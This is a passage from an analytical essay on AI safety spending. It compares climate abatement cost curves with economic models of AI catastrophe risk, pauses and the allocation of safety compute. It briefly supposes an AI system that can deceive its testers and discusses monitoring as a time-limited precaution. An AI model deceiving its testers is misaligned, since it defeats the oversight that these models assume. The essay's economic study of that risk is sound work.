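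A ranked list of AI safety measures would have the same weakness. If two monitoring systems each catch half of an AI system's dangerous actions, adding their catch rates gives 100%. Together they would catch 75% if their failures were independent, and 50% if they missed the same actions.

The most disputed entries are the "negative-cost" options at the cheap end, such as insulation that saves more on heating bills than it costs. If these savings are real, it is odd that so many people haven't taken them. One explanation is that the list omits unbilled costs, such as the time and disruption of having builders in the house. The true cost may then be positive, and the curve is too low. Another explanation is that people overlook good investments, or that landlords won't pay for insulation when their tenants get the savings. In that case some abatement would make society richer, and a curve that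 starts at zero is too high.

DICE avoids the dispute by assuming that any money-saving options are adopted in the baseline. Grubb and colleagues give this as one reason why DICE's curves look more expensive than McKinsey's. DICE also omits some of the options that McKinsey included.

An AI modeler likewise has to decide whether safety work that pays for itself by making a product more reliable belongs in the baseline risk or on the curve as a cheap first step. Counting it in both places would make safety spending look more effective than it is.

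### Projections and actual prices

In the decade after 2010, the global average cost of solar electricity fell to about a fifth of its starting level, a decline of roughly 15 percent a year. Onshore wind became about 30 percent cheaper. Offshore wind, which experts had long considered exceptionally difficult and expensive, reached contract prices a third of its cost five years earlier.

Hardly anyone had projected how far solar costs would fall. Grubb and colleagues compared these costs with projections that a wide range of institutions, including the UN's climate panel, made in 2011 and 2012. By about 2020, solar power already cost well below what they had projected for 2030. Many of the options in the middle of McKinsey's 2009 curve also became much cheaper, so that curve was too high as well, even though it was lower than DICE's.

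Grubb and colleagues compared the 2030 abatement cost curves in successive versions of DICE. The projected cost of cutting emissions by 10 billion tons fell by two thirds over several versions, then rose again in 2016, while real clean technology was getting cheaper.

Changes to DICE's two cost parameters, the backstop price and the exponent of the cost curve, are enough to explain a large rise in the cost of cutting emissions in the 2016 version. If 10 billion tons is about a fifth of baseline emissions in 2030, cutting the last of those tons costs $19 with the 2013 parameters and $39 with the 2016 ones, both in 2010 dollars. The higher backstop price accounts for a little more than half of the increase, and the lower exponent for the rest. In DICE-2023, the last ton of a one-fifth cut costs about $41 in the same dollars, although that version's emissions include more gases. The fall in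 solar prices therefore hasn't made modest cuts any cheaper in DICE.

Modelers do not always overestimate costs. Solar power is an obvious example of an overestimate because it succeeded. Nordhaus's 1973 study was far too pessimistic about solar power, but it was too optimistic about breeder reactors, which it expected to start taking over around 2020. The record suggests that a single technology can overturn a cost estimate within ten years, partly because building more of it makes it cheaper. A single number published without a range is therefore likely to prove wrong fairly soon.

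### Why the last tons may still be expensive

Defenders of a high backstop price can reply that solar power mostly replaces coal and gas plants, which are in the middle of the curve. The backstop price depends on the emissions that remain once most electricity is clean, such as those from aircraft, cattle, and generating power when there is little sun or wind. Grubb and colleagues accept that the variability of wind and solar may limit their use, but only at high shares of supply. They note that renewables already provided half of Denmark's electricity and that storage was getting cheaper.

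The backstop estimates fit this reply. DICE's inflation-adjusted backstop price for 2050 fell by only about 5 percent between the 2016 and 2023 versions. This is fairly weak evidence, because the estimate depends on the kind of models that forecast solar costs poorly.

If the middle tons have become much cheaper and the last ones haven't, the modeler should keep the backstop price and raise the exponent rather than lower the whole curve. In DICE-2023, the last ton needed to cut emissions in half costs $170 in 2050. Halving that cost while keeping the $515 backstop requires raising the exponent from 2.6 to 3.6. At a carbon price of $115, the control rate then rises from 39 to 56 percent. Grubb and colleagues allow for this possibility when they suggest that DICE's curve is either too high or "insufficiently nonlinear".

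The same problem could arise with AI. A discovery that made ordinary safety testing much cheaper would lower the cost of the first reductions in risk, but it might not lower the cost of reducing the risk from a system that can deceive its testers. A modeler with a single level parameter would have to lower both costs together.

### How Jones sets the level for AI

AI safety has no equivalent of the price of a megawatt-hour, because no market sells reductions in catastrophe risk. Nobody can measure that risk the way a power company counts tons of CO2, and no engineering model simulates the effect of doubling a safety budget.

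Jones therefore sets the level of the whole curve by assuming that spending one year's GDP on safety would remove half of the mitigable risk. Jones calls this fraction ξ (xi).

The assumption has a clear unit, but nobody has experience of spending on that scale. *The Economics of p(doom)* cites an estimate that the world spent around $50 million on reducing catastrophic AI risk in 2020. A year's US GDP is about 600,000 times as large, so even if spending has grown a hundredfold since then, the assumption extrapolates far beyond it.

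Jones offers the Covid-19 pandemic as a rough check on the results. The United States gave up nearly 4 percent of GDP in response to a disease that killed about 0.3 percent of people, so a similar sacrifice might be reasonable for an AI risk of 1 percent. This is useful evidence about what people will give up when they are frightened, but it can't help set the cost curve because the 0.3 percent died despite the restrictions. Setting the curve would require an estimate of how many more people would have died without them.

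### Ten million guesses

Because the baseline values are uncertain, Jones also solves the model 10 million times with parameters drawn at random from ranges in which every value is equally likely.

| Parameter | Baseline | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction risk with no safety spending | 1% | 0 to 2% |
| Mitigable share of the risk (φ) | 0.5 | 0 to 1 |
| Share of mitigable risk removed by a year's GDP (ξ) | 0.5 | 0 to 0.99 |
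| Value of life, in years of consumption | 180 | 90 to 270 |
| Years until the risk strikes | 10 | 5 to 20 |

Optimal spending averages 8.1 percent of GDP a year across these draws. It is zero in 33 percent of them and at least 1 percent of GDP in 65 percent. Jones repeats the exercise twice, once giving weight to a future generation as large as the present population and once allowing the risk to be as high as 10 percent.

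These simulations appear to share the baseline's mistake of comparing one year's cost with the benefit of many years of spending. The last column below is a new calculation that counts the cost in every year until the risk strikes. (Without that correction, the same method gives 33 percent for the first row, in line with Jones's result.)

| Simulation | Mean spending, published | Zero spending, published | Zero spending, all years counted |
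|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline ranges | 8.1% of GDP | 33% of draws | about 85% |
| With a future generation | 18.4% | 15% | about 61% |
| Risk of up to 10% | 20.7% | 13% | about 50% |

With the baseline ranges, the correction, which counts every year's cost, lowers mean spending to roughly half a percent of GDP, and only about 12 percent of draws justify spending 1 percent or more. Most draws therefore don't support Jones's conclusion, reported by Gilson (2026) in an article for Stanford's business school, that the United States should spend at least 1 percent of GDP, or more than $310 billion a year. Jones also told Gilson that "the right number is way bigger than anything we're spending now", which may well still be true, since even a tenth of a percent of US GDP is $30 billion a year.

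Gilson explains the zeros as cases where the risk is negligible or safety efforts don't work. The shape of the curve also matters, since a DICE-type curve would give some spending in every draw with any mitigable risk.

A planner has to choose one budget before finding out which draw is closest to the truth, so they should pick the budget with the best average result across the draws, rather than average the best budgets for each draw. With all years counted and the baseline ranges, in which the risk is at most 2 percent, the first dollar of safety spending yields about 50 cents of expected benefit, so the best single budget is zero. If the risk can be as high as 10 percent, the first dollar yields about $2.50 and spending is clearly worthwhile.

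Jones also draws each parameter independently. If AI is dangerous because the technical problem is hard, high risk and ineffective spending will tend to occur together, so independent draws will include too many cases in which a large risk is cheap to remove.

### Other estimates and what they measure

Better evidence about effectiveness would help, but most of the available numbers don't measure it. The survey Jones cites asked more than 2,500 AI researchers about the size of the existential risk. Their answers can help set the risk before extra spending, but not ξ.

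Proposals for safety budgets usually specify how much money or computing power to commit. In 2023 OpenAI pledged to devote 20 percent of the computing power it had secured by then to research on aligning superintelligent AI over the next four years. A group of scientists led by Yoshua Bengio has called for at least a third of AI research budgets to go to safety and ethical use. A modeler would still have to estimate how much risk these resources would remove.

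The closest thing to a recent estimate of effectiveness measures safety spending in computing power. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan (2026) considers an AI lab that moves some of its chips from serving customers to safety research during an 18-month period of rapid progress. Customers lose 11.5 percent of the value of the services they would otherwise have received in that period, or about two months' worth. In a scenario based on forecasters' judgments, the shift lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 51 percent. With a starting probability of 25 percent, it falls to 14 percent.

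Measured in probability, the extra research seems to work better in the second case, removing 44 percent of the risk rather than 32 percent. But measured in cumulative hazard, the reduction is about 48 percent in both cases. With risks this large, a modeler could cause confusion by not saying which measure a mitigated fraction refers to.

Gan's figures don't give a cost in dollars. Converting them would require putting a value on the lost services, and the result would apply only to a lab like the one in the scenario. Comparing ξ with Gan's estimate would also mean deciding how much of society's safety spending could usefully go into computing power.

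### What people would pay

In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner calculate what share of consumption people would give up to move from a future in which advanced AI might kill everyone to one in which it is certainly safe. They do not address how effective safety spending would be. To eliminate a 10 percent risk of immediate extinction, people would give up 87.5 percent of consumption every year, forever. Adding a 10 percent chance of extinction fifty years later raises the share to 93.9 percent. If both risks are 1 percent, the share is about 25 percent.

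These results use logarithmic utility, a 3 percent discount rate and economic growth of 30 percent a year. The paper treats logarithmic utility as a conservative choice. With the higher risk aversion that most studies find, people who couldn't stop AI would give up nearly everything to make it safe.

The percentages also depend on the minimum consumption that makes life worth living. The published figures imply that consumption today is about 47,000 times that minimum, which would make the minimum roughly a dollar a year. A year of life is then worth 10.8 times annual consumption, compared with six times in Jones's model of when to stop AI. Using six instead lowers the 87.5 percent to 80 percent. The change is modest because people would mostly be protecting the enormous growth that the model assumes.

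Growiec and Prettner conclude that current underinvestment in safety is "colossal". Their calculation doesn't establish that, because it includes no curve relating spending to risk reduction. If safety spending had no effect, people would still be willing to pay 87.5 percent of consumption for a guarantee of safety, but the right amount to spend would be zero. A planner could use their result to estimate the value of removing the risk, but would also need a cost curve to decide how much to spend.

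### Choosing the numbers

A modeler who has to guess can make the guesses easier to check, first by stating the unit in full. "Spending 1 percent of GDP halves the risk" does not specify whether the spending happens once or every year for a decade, whether GDP is US or world GDP, or whether the risk is the total or only the mitigable part. In Jones's results, counting the cost of one year instead of ten has the same effect as making the risk ten times as large.

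The next step is to anchor the curve at two points, preferably budgets that somebody might propose. Suppose an expert panel judges that spending $10 billion a year for ten years would remove 5 percent of the mitigable risk, and that $300 billion a year, or 1 percent of US GDP, would remove 25 percent. (Both figures are invented.) The second budget is 30 times the first and removes 5 times as much risk, so a DICE-type power curve needs an exponent of ln 30/ln 5, or about 2.1.

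A second anchor can also rule out a curve that fits the first. Jones's exponential has only one parameter for effectiveness, α. The first anchor requires α to be about 154 and the second about 29, so the curve cannot pass through both.

Even with two anchors, the modeler shouldn't trust the curve far beyond them. In the table, the $300 billion anchor stays fixed and only the panel's judgment about the $10 billion budget changes.

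| Risk removed by $10 billion a year | Exponent | Risk removed by $50 billion a year | Cost of removing all mitigable risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.3 | 7% | 6.5% of GDP a year |
| 5% | 2.1 | 11% | 19% |
| 10% | 3.7 | 15% | 172% |

At $50 billion a year, which is between the anchors, the three curves differ by a factor of about two. But the cost of removing all the mitigable risk differs by a factor of 26, and for the panel that is most optimistic about small budgets, that cost exceeds the whole economy. A modeler who wants a backstop price therefore needs separate evidence about the expensive end of the curve.

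Each anchor should come with a range, and the modeler should say which guesses are likely to be wrong in the same direction. Experts who overestimate what $10 billion would achieve will probably also overestimate what $300 billion would achieve. Drawing the two estimates independently would sometimes produce absurd curves in which the larger budget removes less risk than the smaller one.

Finally, the modeler should vary one parameter at a time and report which one changes the result most. Jones's published results include such a test, in which counting all ten years of cost makes the figures apply to a starting risk of 10 percent instead of 1 percent.

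| Parameter changed | Optimal spending, share of GDP | Mitigated fraction |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15.8% | 67% |
| Risk of 5% or 20% | 8.3% or 23.2% | 44% or 80% |
| Mitigable share of 0.2 or 0.8 | 5.9% or 20.8% | 33% or 76% |
| Effectiveness (ξ) of 0.2 or 0.8 | 7.2% or 12.5% | 15% or 87% |
| Value of life of $5 million or $15 million | 8.3% or 20.2% | 44% or 75% |

The size of the risk and the mitigable share affect the budget most. Effectiveness has a smaller and less regular effect. Spending falls whether ξ is lower or higher than 0.5, because little safety work is worth buying when it is ineffective, and a smaller budget is enough when it is very effective. But effectiveness has a larger effect than anything else in the table on how much of the mitigable risk society removes, which ranges from 15 to 87 percent as effectiveness varies. Reporting only the budget could therefore make effectiveness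 look like a minor uncertainty.

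## Letting past spending change present cost

Past spending doesn't change present cost in any of the cost curves so far. In DICE, past emissions cuts don't affect the cost of later cuts. Jones's model of AI safety spending has one rate of spending for a whole decade, so it can't be used to compare a dollar spent on research in the first year with a dollar spent in the tenth.

Grubb and colleagues call this assumption "temporal independence" and argue that the evidence contradicts it. Their criticism is probably the most consequential one made of DICE's curve. Changing the exponent or the backstop price mostly affects how much the planner should abate at a given carbon price. Making present cost depend on past spending can turn a budget that starts low and rises into one that starts high and falls.

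### Inertia, learning and research

Inertia is the extra cost of changing a system quickly. A coal plant typically lasts 40 years, and closing it early wastes what it could still have produced. New industries also need time to train workers and build factories. Grubb and colleagues estimate that a major energy transition usually takes 20 to 40 years, although some changes are faster. Nuclear power went from 1 to 25 percent of France's energy in ten years, and coal's share of British electricity fell from 35 percent to under 5 percent in five years.

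Learning by doing means that using a technology makes it cheaper. The cost of solar has fallen by close to 20 percent with each doubling of capacity. Part of that correlation may exist because cheaper panels sell better, but Grubb and colleagues say there is unequivocal evidence that deployment lowers costs.

Research can lower costs before anyone cuts emissions. It also responds to prices. Reviews have found that a 10 percent rise in energy prices leads to 3 to 6 percent more energy patents.

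These mechanisms affect timing differently. Suppose a planner must remove 100 tons over two decades and ignores discounting. If past spending doesn't affect present cost, each decade's cost in dollars is half the square of the tons removed, so removing 50 tons costs $1,250. The table shows the cheapest plan under different assumptions.

| How the past affects cost | Tons removed, first decade | Tons removed, second decade | Share of spending in first decade |
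|---|---|---|---|
| No effect | 50 | 50 | 50% |
| Inertia: only increases in removal cost money | 40 | 60 | 80% |
| Research halves the cost of all second-decade cuts | 33 | 67 | 33% |
| Learning: each ton removed in the first decade makes second-decade cuts 1% cheaper | 45 | 55 | 55% |

With inertia, the planner pays $800 to reach 40 tons and only $200 to go from 40 to 60. Fewer tons disappear in the first decade, but most of the spending happens then. Research has the opposite effect, because the planner waits for cheaper methods. (The table leaves out the cost of the research itself.)

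Learning by doing gives the planner a reason to delay cuts and a reason to make them early. It makes the second decade's cuts 45 percent cheaper, and if that saving would have happened without early cuts, the planner would have removed only 35 tons in the first decade. But the saving depends on removing tons early, so the planner removes 45 tons in that decade instead.

### Three times the spending at the same carbon price

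Vogt-Schilb, Meunier and Hallegatte (2017), in *When starting with the most expensive option makes sense*, found the inertia pattern in a model based on real cost estimates. They compared two models of seven sectors of the world economy from 2007 to 2030, with the same limit on total emissions and, by construction, the same total discounted cost.

In one model, the planner moves along abatement cost curves, as in DICE. In the other, the planner buys equipment, such as insulation or clean power plants, that keeps cutting emissions until it wears out. Each unit costs more if the planner buys faster.

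The carbon price starts at $17 a ton with the cost curves and $18.60 with the equipment. But in the first year, the planner using cost curves spends $100 billion and cuts 12 billion tons, about 40 percent of world emissions, while the planner buying equipment spends $300 billion and cuts less than 1 billion tons.

The budget is smaller because of the shape of the cost curves. Marginal costs rise in a straight line from zero to $17 a ton, so the average ton costs about $8.50 and 12 billion tons cost about $100 billion. But nobody could replace so many power stations, vehicles and buildings in a year.

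An electric car shows why it can make sense to spend so much for a small immediate cut in emissions. Suppose the car costs $7,000 more than an ordinary one and saves 1.43 tons of CO2 a year. Counting only the first year, that is $4,900 a ton. If later years are counted too, with a discount rate of 5 percent and a tenth of such cars wearing out each year, the cost falls to about $730 per discounted ton. This is the right figure to compare with the carbon price, though it is still far above that price in either model.

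Even this lifetime cost can exceed the carbon price when a purchase is worthwhile. Along the best path,

lifetime cost per ton = carbon price + yearly rise in the cost of new equipment

Early in the transition, the planner may still be buying equipment faster each year, so equipment will cost more next year. Buying a unit now avoids that higher price. In the simulation, a $25 option in industry can be better than a $15 option in buildings because industry is more expensive to clean up.

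Vogt-Schilb and colleagues offer these numbers as an illustration rather than a policy proposal. Because both models have the same total cost, the comparison can't establish whether climate policy is expensive. It does show that early spending can be high without learning by doing or a high carbon price.

### Giving DICE a memory

Grubb and colleagues added memory to DICE-2016 by splitting its cost into a lasting part and a temporary part. In the notation used earlier for DICE, abatement then costs this share of output:

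Λ = θ1·[(1 − p)·μ^θ2 + p·(T^θ2/(θ2 + 1))·v^θ2]

Here v is the yearly increase in the control rate μ, and T is a typical transition time, set to 30 years. The parameter p is the system's "pliability", or how far it adapts permanently once society has paid for the change. The formula is the same as DICE's when p = 0, while at p = 1 society pays only while the control rate is rising, and maintaining low emissions afterward costs nothing.

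The factor T^θ2/(θ2 + 1) makes the two parts comparable. If θ1 stays constant and the control rate rises steadily from 0 to 1 over T years, the total cost of the transition is the same for any p. With an exponent of 2.6 and p = 1, society pays 28 percent of θ1 each year for 30 years. Making the transition in half the time would cost six times as much per year and three times as much in total.

With p = 0, spending under the best policy starts at 0.055 percent of GDP and rises toward 1 percent over a century. With p = 1, it starts at about 0.3 percent, stays near that level for a few decades and then declines. Warming stays below 2.3 °C, even with Nordhaus's modest damage estimates. If damages are three times as large, spending starts at 1 percent of GDP and warming stays below 2 °C.

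However, setting p to 1 also makes abatement much cheaper. Before discounting, the same steady 30-year transition followed by 70 years at zero emissions costs about 78 times θ1 with p = 0 but only 8 times θ1 with p = 1. Some of the extra early effort is therefore an ordinary response to a lower price. Grubb and colleagues think the true value of p is between 0.5 and 1, but leave the question to further research.

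DICE-2023's speed limit on the control rate is a cruder form of inertia. It rules out sudden cuts like those in Vogt-Schilb's cost-curve model, so a planner who will need deep cuts later has to start early enough to reach them. But raising the control rate faster adds no cost as long as it stays within the limit, and cutting more today never makes later cuts cheaper. Under the optimal policy, the limit stops constraining abatement after 2030, and from then on the cost of abatement doesn't depend on past abatement.

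### When research justifies waiting

Other climate models with induced innovation give less support for early cuts. As Grubb and colleagues recount, Goulder and Mathai (2000) showed that if research lowers future costs, it is best to cut emissions less at first and wait for the cheaper technology. Learning by doing could increase or decrease the best level of early cuts, though their numerical example suggested an increase.

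Nordhaus built a version of DICE in which research, rather than ordinary abatement, lowers emissions per dollar of output. Emissions fell more slowly than in the standard model. In David Popp's ENTICE model (2004), spending on energy research builds a stock of knowledge that can replace fossil fuels. The gains are modest because energy research has diminishing returns and takes resources from other research that would have raised growth.

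Grubb and colleagues object that cutting emissions does not itself produce any learning in either model. They also point out that in both models fossil fuels are the cheapest choice if climate damage is ignored, so clean energy can never become the cheaper system. These are fair objections to using the models for solar power, which became cheap largely through deployment, but they are weaker for a technology that still exists only in laboratories.

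Goulder and Mathai's result is a reason to postpone some abatement, but not to postpone the research that makes abatement cheaper. The planner in the invented table can wait only because somebody does the research during the first decade.

### Climate models since 2022

*Optimal climate policy as if the transition matters* (Campiglio, Dietz and Venmans, 2022) found that inertia raises emissions and temperatures in the short run, but that it is still best to abandon a significant share of fossil-fuel equipment before it wears out. The paper estimated that today's carbon price should be 33 percent higher than in a model with fixed abatement costs and no inertia or uncertainty. That figure combines all three changes, so inertia alone might have a larger or smaller effect.

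In the 2026 version (Campiglio, Dietz and Venmans), emissions halve within ten years despite inertia. This version uses data on individual firms and plants, which show a small group of extremely dirty assets that society can close early at low cost. Vogt-Schilb's planner cannot do this, because emissions in that model fall only as new equipment arrives.

After those closures, the main obstacle is how fast clean energy can grow. Part of every investment in the model is wasted, and the loss is proportional to the square of the investment divided by the existing stock. Investing seven times as much in the same year therefore wastes 49 times as much. Small industries are affected most, because even modest growth is large relative to their size.

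*Dynamic determinants of optimal global climate policy* (Grubb, Lange and colleagues, 2024) uses a compact model to revisit inertia, innovation and path dependence. The 2023 working-paper version concluded that stronger early action may greatly reduce both climate damage and abatement costs in the long run.

### Safety research as a stock of knowledge

In AI safety, research is the most obvious way for past spending to change present cost, because a method for testing or controlling today's models may also work on later ones. Gan builds this into a model of one AI lab over 18 months of rapid progress. The period starts when AI can fully automate software engineering and ends when it outperforms top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

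Safety research adds to a stock of safety knowledge, S, which lowers the hazard rate:

hazard = (hazard without safety knowledge)·e^(−S)

Adding 0.69 to S halves the hazard from every later model. At the usual level of effort, 5 percent of the lab's compute, S grows by 0.086 a month. Each month of research therefore cuts the remaining hazard from later models by 8.3 percent, and eight months cut it in half. A lab that did those eight months of work last year has half the hazard this year without further spending. If the cost curve did not depend on past spending, the lab would have to spend the same amount again to get the same reduction.

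Like the equipment in Vogt-Schilb's model, this stock lasts, and building it faster costs more per unit because extra compute has diminishing returns. Unlike that equipment, it never wears out. A small stock is also no harder to expand than a large one, which differs from the model of Campiglio and colleagues. The lab in Gan's model can multiply its safety effort several times on the first day. That is plausible for chips, which a lab can reassign quickly, but less plausible for experienced researchers.

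### The judgment behind the yield

The monthly gain of 0.086 comes from forecasters' estimates, not measurements. The AI Futures Project, a group that publishes forecasts and policy proposals about AI, puts the chance of catastrophe during those 18 months at 75 percent if the lab goes at full speed, and at about 40 percent if independent assessors estimate each company's risk and the government caps it.

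These probabilities correspond to cumulative hazards of 1.386 and 0.511. Gan assumes that the regulation would work like a 12-month pause at the start, during which safety research continues at its usual share of compute and the lab's computing power stops growing. The yield σ must then satisfy

1.386·e^(−12σ) + hazard during the pause = 0.511

The pause itself adds only 0.018, because the first model is not very dangerous. The solution is σ = 0.086.

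The estimate of σ is sensitive to the forecast. If the AI Futures Project had said 60 percent instead of 40, the same equation would give a σ of 0.037, less than half as much. The regulation might also reduce risk in other ways, such as by stopping the most dangerous projects, in which case the forecast would be weak evidence of how productive research is. Gan describes the mapping as a modeling assumption and the results as a conditional scenario.

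### Why the research comes early

The fall from 75 to 51 percent mentioned earlier, for an 11.5 percent loss of customer services, depends on the lab using its extra safety compute at the right time. The rules below differ only in that timing, and capability research continues at full speed under all of them.

| Rule | Safety share of compute | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Full speed, no extra safety work | 5% throughout | 75% |
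| Constant effort | 14.8% throughout | 57.7% |
| One switch | 25.8%, then 5% | 52.1% |
| Twelve steps | More than a third at first, falling to 5% | 51.0% |

Better timing alone lowers the probability by almost 7 percentage points at no extra cost to customers. Most of that gain comes from a single switch, so a regulator wouldn't need a complicated schedule.

"Early" here means early in capability, not in time. On Gan's formulas, progress is slow at first and very fast at the end, so the lab takes about 12 of the 18 months to cover the first 30 percent of the distance in capability, which is when the one-switch rule changes. The twelve-step rule reaches its minimum after about 15 months.

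In this model, research is more valuable early because the knowledge gained protects against all the danger still ahead, and very little danger remains by the last week. Early research also takes less away from customers, because the lab has fewer chips and weaker models to offer them at that stage.

The cost advantage of early work depends on the assumption that learning responds to the share of compute used for safety research, not the amount. Under this assumption, the lab learns as much from using a tenth of its chips in the first month as in the last, when it has eight times as many. If the part of safety research that needs compute instead grew with the square root of the lab's total compute, the growth in chips would no longer favor early work, but early work would still have the advantage of protecting more of the future.

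Under the best schedules, the lab cuts safety research to its minimum shortly before the greatest danger, since three quarters of the full-speed hazard falls in the last three months. That makes sense for research whose results would come too late. It would be a mistake for precautions such as monitoring, which protect only while they are running, but Gan's model doesn't represent these separately. A modeler who wants to include both could write

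hazard = H·(1 − m)·e^(−S)

where H is the mitigable hazard with no safety effort, m depends on current spending on precautions, and S depends on past research. The planner can then do research first and save most of the precautions for the dangerous months. This is similar to Goulder and Mathai's advice to do research now and some of the abatement later. The modeler must take care not to count the same budget in both m and S.

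### Why growth models raise safety effort later

Older growth models show the opposite pattern. As Gan describes them, the society in Jones (2016) splits its research effort between raising consumption and saving lives, while scientists in Aschenbrenner (2020) work either on consumption or on safety technology, which accumulates over time. In both, society shifts resources toward safety as it gets richer if the value of extra consumption falls quickly enough.

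As in Jones's model of when to stop AI, people value survival more relative to consumption as they get richer, so paying for safety becomes a smaller sacrifice.

Gan identifies three assumptions that separate the models:

- Gan's regulator gives a unit of customer services the same weight at every date, so growth never makes sacrifice easier.
- The danger in Gan's baseline ends after 18 months, so the value of new safety knowledge falls to zero.
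- Learning depends on the share of compute in safety research, which makes early effort cheap.

How the model treats growing wealth probably matters most over several generations. That treatment is the easiest assumption to defend over 18 months, when a regulator may have a fixed allowance of lost services to use. The assumption about when danger ends is harder to defend, because it requires that an AI system more capable than any human expert pose no further risk once it exists. Gan finds that continuing danger would slow the shift away from safety research but not reverse it.

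The two patterns are compatible, because a society could spend a growing share of its income on safety over a century and still do most of the relevant research at the start of each dangerous transition. A modeler should therefore decide which period the formula covers before choosing a pattern.

### Risk during a pause

A pause gives safety researchers more time but still carries risk. Gan divides the hazard into step hazard, which comes from creating more capable models and so stops during a pause, and state hazard, which comes from operating existing models. State hazard continues during a pause, though it falls as safety knowledge grows.

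For a short pause followed by the same path as before,

hazard saved per month = σ·A − w

where A is the cumulative hazard still ahead and w is the monthly state hazard of the current model. The table applies this to Gan's scenario, with safety research at its usual share. The figures for months 10, 15 and 17 are new calculations from Gan's formulas.

| Month when the pause starts | Hazard removed by a month of learning | Hazard added by a month of waiting | Net saving |
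|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.119 | 0.002 | 0.117 |
| 10 | 0.111 | 0.011 | 0.100 |
| 15 | 0.090 | 0.051 | 0.039 |
| 17 | 0.057 | 0.183 | −0.126 |

Gan finds that a pause stops being worthwhile at month 15.9, when the existing model is so dangerous that using it for another month does more harm than the research prevents. Moving capability researchers' compute into safety work during the pause extends the useful period only to month 16.7.

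An early pause adds little risk here because the scenario assumes that the first model has a state hazard of only about 0.2 percent a month. If existing models were much more dangerous, a pause at any date would look worse unless it also took those models out of use.

Gan also considers a pause in which nobody learns anything about safety. If the lab's computing power is frozen, such a pause can only add risk. But if computing power keeps growing, a 12-month pause at the start lowers the probability of catastrophe by 4.7 percentage points, because the lab later spends less time at each dangerous level.

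That result is hard to trust as a guide to policy because it assumes that a capability gain is equally risky at any speed. Many people worry instead about a "compute overhang", in which unused chips allow a sudden and poorly understood jump in capability when the pause ends. Gan acknowledges that if rapid gains are disproportionately dangerous, catching up quickly could add risk.

### Better research tools and fading knowledge

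A lab may have good reasons to save some of its safety effort for later. Stronger models could make safety research more productive, as the philosopher Nick Bostrom has argued. Dario Amodei, who leads Anthropic, says they have already made it more productive than it was a few years ago. Methods developed on early models may also stop working on later ones, so knowledge gained too soon could lose its value.

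Gan tests both possibilities with a 12-month pause that moves capability research compute into safety.

| Productivity of safety research by the end | Knowledge that survives to the end | Best month to pause | Fall in probability if the pause starts at once | Fall if it starts at the best time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 100% | 0 | 60.2 points | 60.2 points |
| Triples | 100% | 0 | 59.8 | 59.8 |
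| Unchanged | 50% | 2.1 | 44.4 | 44.4 |
| Triples | 50% | 9.2 | 44.8 | 47.9 |

On its own, neither change gives much reason to wait. Together they move the best start to month 9.2, but waiting until then improves the result by only about 3 points. A planner who waited until month 17 would lose far more than that, so uncertainty about the best date favors starting somewhat early.

The loss of knowledge matters more than the timing. If half of the knowledge fades, the pause is worth about 12 to 16 percentage points less, even when it starts at the best moment. A modeler who copies e^(−S) without any fading is therefore being optimistic, like a climate economist who assumes that power plants never wear out.

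The result is similar when compute shifts gradually. For the best ratio of safety compute to customer compute to rise instead of fall, the productivity of safety research would have to grow more than 3.2-fold over the 18 months, and even that would not guarantee a rise.

### Safety work that speeds up capability

Some safety research also makes AI more capable, a problem that has no equivalent for wind turbines in climate policy. For example, a method that gets a model to follow instructions reliably also makes it a better research assistant.

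The model in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) can be used to estimate how much speed would cancel the benefit. Finishing a month sooner adds about 0.083 to cumulative hazard when the lab is already at full speed, and starting with an extra month's worth of safety knowledge removes about 0.115. The benefit would therefore disappear if the same work also moved the finish forward by roughly 1.4 months.

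Faster progress also gives customers better models sooner, which complicates the advice. Gan finds that customers lose less service when safety work speeds up capability, so a regulator could fit more safety work within a fixed limit on lost services.

Uncertainty about this effect can substantially raise the probability of catastrophe when a regulator must fix the compute shares in advance. In the cases Gan tests without the effect, choosing before knowing how safety research works raises that probability by at most 0.15 percentage points at the main budget. When safety work may also advance capability, the increase can reach 5.9 points. In that comparison, learning whether safety work speeds up capability would remove the whole increase, but learning whether safety research is unproductive would not reduce it.

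## Choosing between an optimal budget and a fixed limit

Economists have mostly used these models to estimate the best amount to spend. Others think the models can't support such an estimate, and would have society set a limit on the harm and find the cheapest way to stay within it. Governments have done this for climate change, and some proposals would do it for AI.

### Why some economists reject the optimum

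Pindyck (2013), in *Climate Change Policy*, called models like DICE "close to useless" for policy analysis, because modelers are free to choose inputs that produce almost any answer. Nordhaus's 2008 work implied a social cost of carbon of about $20 or less, while the British economist Nicholas Stern's implied more than $200. According to Pindyck, each would have reached the other's answer with the other's assumptions.

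Pindyck mainly criticizes the damage function. No theory determines its shape, and nobody has data on an economy after 5 °C of warming, so modelers pick parameters that match common beliefs about the damage from 2 to 4 °C. Nordhaus supported one version by citing the UN climate panel's estimate that 4 °C of warming could cost 1 to 5 percent of GDP, but the panel had taken that estimate from a survey of models of the same kind.

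The amount of warming is uncertain too, because it depends on feedbacks. Suppose a doubling of CO2 would warm the planet by 1.2 °C without feedbacks, and feedbacks divide that figure by 1 − f. If f is 0.6, the planet warms by 3 °C. If f is 0.4, it warms by 2 °C, but if f is 0.8, it warms by 6 °C. Underestimating f therefore changes the expected warming much more than overestimating it by the same amount.

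In a 2017 follow-up, Pindyck argued that running a model many times with random parameters doesn't help, because nobody knows the right probabilities for the parameters either. Jones's 10 million draws are open to the same criticism, since the best single budget depends on where the guessed range for one parameter ends.

Martin Weitzman raised a different objection in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009), arguing that even unlikely extreme outcomes can matter more than the discount rate. As Nordhaus (2010) explains it, Weitzman's "Dismal Theorem" gives conditions under which the expected loss from rare disasters has no upper limit and cost-benefit analysis no longer works.

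This can happen, for example, if each further halving of consumption is half as likely as the one before, and an extra dollar is worth four times as much each time consumption halves. Each halving then adds twice as much to the expected value of a dollar as the previous one, so the total grows without limit. If each halving were only a tenth as likely as the one before, the total would be finite.

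Nordhaus (2009), in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem*, agreed that the choice of probability distribution matters, but found that the theorem's conditions fail in a wide range of cases. Weitzman (2011) later wrote that he was more committed to the basic ideas than to the technical details. In modeling AI risk, Jones keeps even the loss from extinction finite by valuing a life at 180 years of consumption, but the model's answer then depends heavily on that value.

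Stern, Joseph Stiglitz and Charlotte Taylor argued in 2022 that standard climate models are badly suited to immense and poorly understood risks. They preferred to choose a temperature limit based on the dangers and then work out how to meet it.

### Why others keep calculating

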